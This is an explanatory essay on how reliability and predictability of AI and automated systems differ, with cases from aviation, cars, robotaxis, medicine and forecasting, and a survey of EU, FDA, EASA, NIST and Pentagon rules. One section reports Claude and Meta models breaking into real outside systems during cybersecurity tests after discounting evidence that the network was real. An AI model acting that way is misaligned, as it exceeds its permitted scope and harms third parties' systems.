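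Poor predictability does not fully explain the accidents. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and seem to have used the same switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the motor was apparently back on shortly before the crash. MCAS was also unreliable in the ordinary sense, since one bad sensor could set it off. Comparing two sensors would have made false activations rarer, and a clear signal that MCAS was active would have made its behaviour easier to follow. Either change might have saved the Lion Air flight.

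### What accident reports leave out

Investigators can show how a failure got past each safeguard, sometimes second by second, but they mostly study journeys that ended badly. Officers on other ships probably also stopped cross-checking their GPS and reached port without trouble. Without a count of those voyages, investigators can't tell how much skipping the checks raised the risk, or whether crews did any better with less reliable equipment whose faults they understood more fully.

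Readers of an accident report know the outcome, so the clues also look more obvious to them than they were at the time. The *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead, which now looks like an obvious description of a shoal. Woods and Sarter observe that reviewers of such accidents tend to ask why nobody connected the clues when all the information was available. The officer on watch received them one at a time, while looking at a map that had seemed right all evening, though that doesn't excuse him for claiming to have seen a buoy.

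The conclusion also depends on where investigators stop looking for causes. *Perspectives on Human Error* argues that people tend to stop once they find an individual who made a mistake. Indonesia's investigators went further with the Lion Air crash and, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, listed nine contributing factors, including the dependence on a single sensor. Removing any one of them would have made the accident less likely or less serious, so the list doesn't show how much of the accident was due to unpredictability.

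Accident reports can also rely on the theory they seem to confirm. The NTSB cites the complacency experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues to help explain why the *Royal Majesty*'s officers monitored their equipment so poorly. The grounding is therefore weak independent evidence for that theory, though it illustrates it vividly.

### Cars that need a driver's attention

Driver-assistance systems steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed a long investigation of Tesla's version, Autopilot. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and identified a pattern in 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in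 19 of those for at least ten.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, and that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. These findings concern predictability. They do not show whether cars on Autopilot crashed more or less often than cars driven by hand, because the agency examined crashes and had no comparable count of safe miles.

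Drivers can also predict a failure and still not be ready for it, because they may not be watching the road when it happens. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a concrete barrier at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. He had told his wife and a friend that the car had veered towards that barrier before, but the NTSB's 2020 report found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone when it crashed.

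### Robotaxis

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their passengers depend much more directly on reliability. Their average record is good. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. That figure is rough because such crashes were rare, but the cars also had far fewer crashes with less serious injuries, which are common enough to measure more precisely. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. The study also covered far fewer miles than the 275 million without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to compare death rates.

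Few people would have predicted the cars' 2026 errors from this record. California banned Waymo from its freeways, effective 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a stretch of Highway 101 that was closed for construction, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country and, at the end of the month, recalled its whole fleet over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

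School buses have been a more persistent problem. Waymo's cars had driven past stopped buses whose red lights were flashing, and the company updated its software in November 2025 to prevent this. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* cites the agency as saying that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. Waymo was expanding at the time, so the rate per mile may still have fallen, but a parent could not safely assume the problem was gone.

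A crash rate counts these incidents only if they end in a collision. They are also odd by human standards, because most drivers easily understand a stopped school bus or a police officer's raised hand. The cars share their software, so if one mishandles a situation, the next is likely to mishandle it too. Three different human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks.

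Shared errors have one advantage, because people can guard against them once they know the pattern. The freeway ban does this crudely, since it also keeps the cars off open, empty freeways. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban makes some journeys more dangerous by leaving people to drive themselves. But Waymo only began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after Kusano and colleagues had collected their data, so those data are poor evidence about freeways. A regulator therefore faces the reference-class problem again, and has to decide before anyone has enough freeway miles to judge by.

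### Mammograms, colonoscopies and sepsis alerts

In medicine, the best evidence of benefit from an opaque system comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

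The main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

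The 12% drop in interval cancers is based on roughly 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The evidence is much clearer that AI reduced the workload and helped find more cancers.

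The trial did not require anyone to follow the AI's reasoning or foresee its individual mistakes, which supports London's case for judging opaque systems by trials. A radiologist could not have learned as much from experience, because an interval cancer may take two years to appear and is often found at another clinic. The trial did involve a kind of forecast, though, because the risk score was used to decide how to allocate the second radiologist's time. It tested the AI and radiologists together, so it cannot show how the AI would perform without a radiologist.

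A trial of people working with AI also doesn't show what happens when they have to work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four centres in Poland where doctors had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

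The drop probably happened because the doctors had got used to the AI pointing things out. However, the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in workload or patients may account for some of it. If the effect is real, it undermines the assumption in the earlier calculation about aids A and B that the operator stays 80% accurate on the cases they take back. People who know exactly when an aid will fail gain less from that knowledge if using the aid has made them worse at the job.

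Other systems have turned out to be much less reliable than their makers promised. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. At Michigan it was 0.63. Their figures give this table:

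| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 95% |

The program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight of its alerts were false. The absence of an alert was little reassurance, because it lowered a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 6.6% to 5.4%. The program was right in 80% of hospital stays, while one that never raised an alert would have been right in 93%.

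Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to adjust the program before using it. Adjusting the alert threshold would trade false alerts for missed cases, but it would not raise the discrimination of 0.63. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have misjudged the program's reliability, and its doctors would have had little chance of predicting which patients the program would miss.

### Learning when to rely on a hurricane forecast

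Weather forecasters get much better feedback. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools (AFP, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its inner workings are no easier to follow than a mammography program's, but forecasters can check its predictions within days against the storm's actual path.

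Forecasters can also compare the model's predicted track with those of other models before they commit to a forecast, and over a season they can see which kinds of storm it handles badly. This gives them a chance to learn its error boundary as well as its average error. Much like the workers in Bansal and colleagues' inspection game, they see a result after every decision.

The forecasters may even have been too cautious. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on storm strength. A forecaster who had followed the model's track more closely would have done better on average, but nobody could be sure of that at the start of the season.

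Even hurricane forecasters get limited feedback on their models. A model may produce dozens of forecasts for one storm, but these are not independent tests, since a model that is wrong about the storm on Monday will often be wrong on Tuesday too. Each season also brings few storms of any unusual kind, so forecasters may know how well the model predicts an ordinary Atlantic hurricane but have almost no evidence of how well it predicts one that turns sharply towards a city.

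### Agents that took real systems for simulated ones

AI agents can be wrong about their situation. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, gave it too little weight and continued their tasks. Anthropic judged this behaviour reckless and misaligned, and found no attempt to conceal it.

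Other developers have had similar incidents. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) describes one.

The testers could predict that a model instructed to break into a simulated network would try, but they did not foresee that it would continue when evidence suggested that the network was real. To predict that, they would have needed to know how much weight the model gave to avoiding harm when its instructions and the evidence conflicted, the kind of knowledge that Roff and Danks require for thick trust. Past tests on simulated networks could not have shown this, because the instructions in those tests correctly described the network.

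These disclosures have the same limits as accident reports. They describe four failures, but not how often models in a similar position noticed the mistake and stopped. Regardless of that rate, if the testers had checked that the network was cut off, the models could not have reached anyone else's systems, whatever they believed about where they were.

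## What do safety rules require of AI in critical settings?

Most safety rules for AI require reliability in some form. They require less for predictability, usually only that developers tell users about known failures. Neither the main civil rules nor the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets a minimum for how well users must be able to foresee failures.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and policing, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles matter most here:

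- **Article 13, on transparency.** Organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions have to state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they also have to report performance for particular groups of people.
- **Article 14, on human oversight.** The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
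- **Article 15, on accuracy and robustness.** A system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and perform consistently throughout its life.

Article 15 is about reliability and consistency. Article 13 does more for predictability, but only if a system's failures follow a pattern that can be described. The developer of aid A from the earlier calculation would have to list the cases it always gets wrong. The developer of aid B, whose failures are random, could say little more than that it is right 90% of the time.

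The provision on automation bias is probably less useful than it sounds, because a general warning not to rely too much on a system doesn't indicate which answers to check. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, people caught more failures after learning when the automation was less reliable.

None of the three articles applied in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

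One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. If a developer follows an official harmonised standard, the law presumes that its system meets the matching requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Developers will also have to prepare technical documentation and complete a *conformity assessment*, which an outside body carries out for many medical devices. But assessors do not yet have an agreed test for whether a system is transparent enough for its users.

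The duties on medical AI may also shrink. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit them where product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify the cases. Mondaq described the provisional deal behind this change as a way to reduce overlap with medical device law. If the Commission treats the two sets of rules as equivalent on transparency, device law's rules on what manufacturers must reveal about failures will matter a good deal.

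### Machine learning in aircraft

The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, because the Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what that should mean in practice. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

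Engineers can trace the written requirements for conventional aviation software through to its code. They can't do this with a learned program, so EASA proposes *learning assurance*, evidence about the data, the training and the tests. The developer also defines an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work reliably. For example, a system that finds runways in camera images might be limited to daylight and certain kinds of runway. Aviation's usual limit on catastrophic failures also applies, and it is too strict to prove by testing alone.

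EASA comes closer than other civil regulators to requiring that systems be predictable to their users. Its concept paper asks developers to monitor whether the system is still inside its domain and to warn the crew of unsafe conditions early enough for them to respond. The brief chirp from the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* would not have met that standard.

But this kind of monitor mainly catches unfamiliar conditions. If the runway system makes a mistake on a clear day at an ordinary airport, every input may look normal and the crew may get no warning.

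### Medical devices that change after approval

A manufacturer can retrain an AI medical device after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed it. In 2022, Congress addressed this by allowing the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

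The plan makes updates more predictable to the regulator. How predictable they are to doctors depends on what the manufacturer tests and tells them. In the earlier example, an aid goes from 95% to 98% accuracy but starts to make mistakes about elderly patients. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients are elderly, and the old version was always right about them. If all 20 of the new version's errors are in this group, its error rate there rises from zero to 10%. A plan that required tests only of overall accuracy would allow this update.

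The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers tell users about changes, which would help if the notice mentioned elderly patients. Under a stricter plan, the manufacturer could also count the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In this example that count would be 20, which would reveal the problem before any doctor encountered it.

In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for machine learning in medical devices. They recommend testing the person and the AI as a team, and telling users about a device's known limitations and its performance in relevant subgroups. Testing the team is a good way to find out whether doctors can cope with a device's errors, even if nobody asks them to predict those errors.

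### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes systems for purely military use. The best-known military rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input.

The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, though it never uses the word "predictability". It does not specify who must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do. An engineer might expect a weapon to treat a certain heat pattern as a tank, while the soldier who launches it does not know that a burning lorry gives off the same pattern.

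Other provisions help the soldier more. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions the weapon will take itself. Training must cover the weapon's limitations in realistic conditions. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or stop or request further instructions. If that limit works, a commander who can't predict the weapon's route could still predict where and when the danger ends.

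The directive's definition of failure is also unusually broad. It covers "actual or perceived" loss of function, and its list of causes includes unanticipated battlefield situations and poor interaction between people and machines. Under this definition, a designer could not dismiss a surprise as easily as the aircraft designers who told the pilots Woods and Sarter describe that the automation had performed as designed.

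On reliability, the directive requires tests in realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended attack could do. It sets no numerical threshold for that standard. It also does not require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that requirement.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use. They must also review a modified weapon if its algorithms or intended surroundings differ substantially from the approved version. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend ships or bases by shooting down incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

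Outsiders can hardly tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The wording has also softened. The 2012 version required testing to "ensure" the results, while the new one calls for "sufficient confidence" (Scharre, 2023). The newer wording is at least more realistic, because no finite test can guarantee how a weapon will behave.

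GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists no version later than January 2023, although pressure for change has grown. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because it determines which weapons get a senior review. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a step towards new legislation, though a panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

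### Two kinds of predictability

The clearest account of what "function as anticipated" could mean comes from Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It separates three ideas:

- **Technical predictability** is how far a system will perform a task as well as it did in testing or earlier use.
- **Operational predictability** is how far people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular operation.
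- **Understandability** is how well a given person can understand the system and why it acts as it does.

A drone that found 95% of the rooms in its trials exploring buildings is technically predictable if it finds about 95% in a new town too. But the soldiers outside may have no idea which door it will try next, so its operational predictability can be low even if it never fails. Understandability is separate from both kinds of predictability, since even an engineer who understood the drone's search method might be unable to guess the door.

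Technical predictability is close to reliability that carries over to new conditions. Operational predictability is closer to what a supervisor needs, but it concerns all of a system's actions. Soldiers using a drone to search a building may not care which door it picks, but they do care whether it will miss a room with someone in it. A rule on predictability would therefore have to specify what people should be able to foresee.

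A rule requiring an AI system to be predictable or understandable would have to specify who is using it and where. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) concludes that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, since both depend on the person and the surroundings. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the 2020 report, says it is unclear how anyone could measure and enforce a suitable threshold.

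Governments have not always distinguished reliability from predictability. Spazian and colleagues quote a 2020 summary from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that lists "reliability and predictability" as one item among several characteristics. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, international debates treat both, along with explainability and understandability, as parts of "transparency". Under a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, states should test military AI rigorously and train users to understand its limits and resist automation bias. These measures partly address reliability and predictability, but the declaration does not set a standard for prediction.

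Some organisations outside government are more precise. HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025) lists correctness, reliability and predictability as separate weaknesses of generative AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross went furthest in 2021, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That proposal focuses on effects, so it would not necessarily ban a drone whose route nobody could predict.

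Wood (2024) argues that soldiers need to be able to predict an AI system's behaviour much more than they need an explanation of it. Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, replies in effect that people who don't understand a system well enough will lose the ability to predict it. Both can be right, because experience may be enough to predict a system in familiar conditions, but soldiers will probably need some understanding of it when conditions change.

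Unpredictability also makes it hard to decide who is responsible. Spazian and colleagues describe a "known unknowns" paradox. It may be unfair to blame a commander for a specific failure that nobody could have anticipated, yet the commander could have anticipated some failure, because all autonomous systems fail sometimes. A reliability figure can help in deciding whether the overall risk is acceptable, but it gives the commander no way to avoid the particular failure.

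### NIST and ISO

The voluntary standards define reliability differently. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework includes a period of time and conditions in its definition. ISO/IEC's standard on AI terminology mentions neither and defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, which is closer to consistency.

The ISO/IEC standard defines predictability as a property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output. This definition takes the observer into account but leaves open whether the assumptions must cover failures. A radiologist can reliably assume that an AI will flag about 5% of scans and still not be able to tell which flags are wrong.

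NIST's framework does not list predictability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, but it recommends that organisations document the limits of a system's knowledge and how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed. Doing this well would give users much of what they need to foresee failures. However, the framework is voluntary, and the ISO/IEC standard only defines terms.

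### Would an accurate but unpredictable diagnostic model comply?

Suppose a program checks chest scans for tumours. In a large, well-run test, it reads 96% of scans correctly, while doctors working alone read 90% correctly. Doctors can't predict which scans the program will get wrong, and the developer has looked for a pattern in its errors and found none.

| Rule | Why the program might pass | Why it might fail |
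|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 15** | It is more accurate than doctors | Its accuracy may drop at other hospitals or over time |
| **AI Act, Article 13** | The developer states the accuracy and has no known pattern to report | A competent developer would have found a pattern, or the instructions omit a group it serves badly |
| **AI Act, Article 14** | Doctors can reject its answers | They may not understand its limits well enough to oversee it |
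| **FDA review** | Trials show that it improves diagnosis | Results with doctors may be worse than results for the program alone |
| **NIST framework** | It is valid and reliable in the tested conditions | The developer can't describe the limits of its knowledge in any detail |
| **ISO/IEC definition of predictability** | Users can assume that about 96% of its answers are right | Users can't make reliable assumptions about any particular answer |

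Article 14 is the most difficult of these to interpret. On a strict reading, doctors don't understand a system's limitations unless they know when it will fail. On a lenient reading, it is enough for them to know that it is wrong about 4% of the time. The lenient reading seems more likely to prevail, because the Act requires only appropriate and proportionate oversight, and the strict reading could rule out many useful systems that read medical images. A future harmonised standard might settle the question.

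Giving doctors the right to reject the program's answers would not achieve much here. As with aid B, doctors could not tell which answers to reject, and if they overruled the program whenever they disagreed, accuracy would return to 90%. The hospital could show that it had human oversight, but that oversight would make its patients worse off.

In December 2026, the program would not have to comply with Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act. EU medical device law already requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended, and its instructions to include warnings and limitations. If the developer put the program on the market before August 2028 and then made no major changes to its design, the AI Act's high-risk duties might never apply to it.

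None of the rules above requires a direct test of predictability. A regulator could run one by asking trained doctors to forecast how likely the program was to be right on each of a set of new scans. A doctor who knew only the overall accuracy would say 96% every time and get an average Brier score of 0.96 × 0.04, or about 0.038. If doctors did no better than this after training, the regulator would have good evidence that they couldn't foresee the program's failures.

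### Could a demand for predictability cost lives?

Developers and some lawyers already think Europe asks too much of high-risk AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the demands excessive and the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". Her complaint is general, but it would apply more strongly to a rule that excluded accurate systems because their errors were hard to predict.

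Such a rule could do a lot of harm. Suppose a hospital group reads 50,000 scans a year, of which doctors working alone would misread 5,000 and the diagnostic program would misread 2,000. If a regulator kept the program out of use for three years while the developer searched for a pattern in its mistakes, there would be 9,000 extra errors, and some of the patients affected would die. The Swedish screening trial shows that an opaque system can help even when nobody can predict its individual mistakes.

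How strong this objection is depends on the alternative. Suppose another program is right about 92% of scans, and doctors can recognise half of its failures and read those scans themselves with their usual accuracy. Together they would be right about

0.92 + 0.04 × 0.9 = 95.6%

of scans, and make 2,200 errors a year. Insisting on the more predictable program would then cost 200 errors a year instead of 3,000. A regulator might accept that if the hospitals expected to change their scanners soon, because doctors who know a program's weaknesses have a better chance of noticing new ones. Without such an alternative, a ban is much harder to defend.

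A better rule would require predictability to the extent that a system's safety depends on people. A manufacturer that argues its program is safe because doctors will catch its mistakes should have to show that they can. One that argues its program is safe because it rarely makes mistakes should have to show that with enough cases from hospitals like the ones that will use it. The diagnostic program could pass the second test but not the first. Driver-assistance systems would have to pass the first, since their safety depends on the driver taking over in time.
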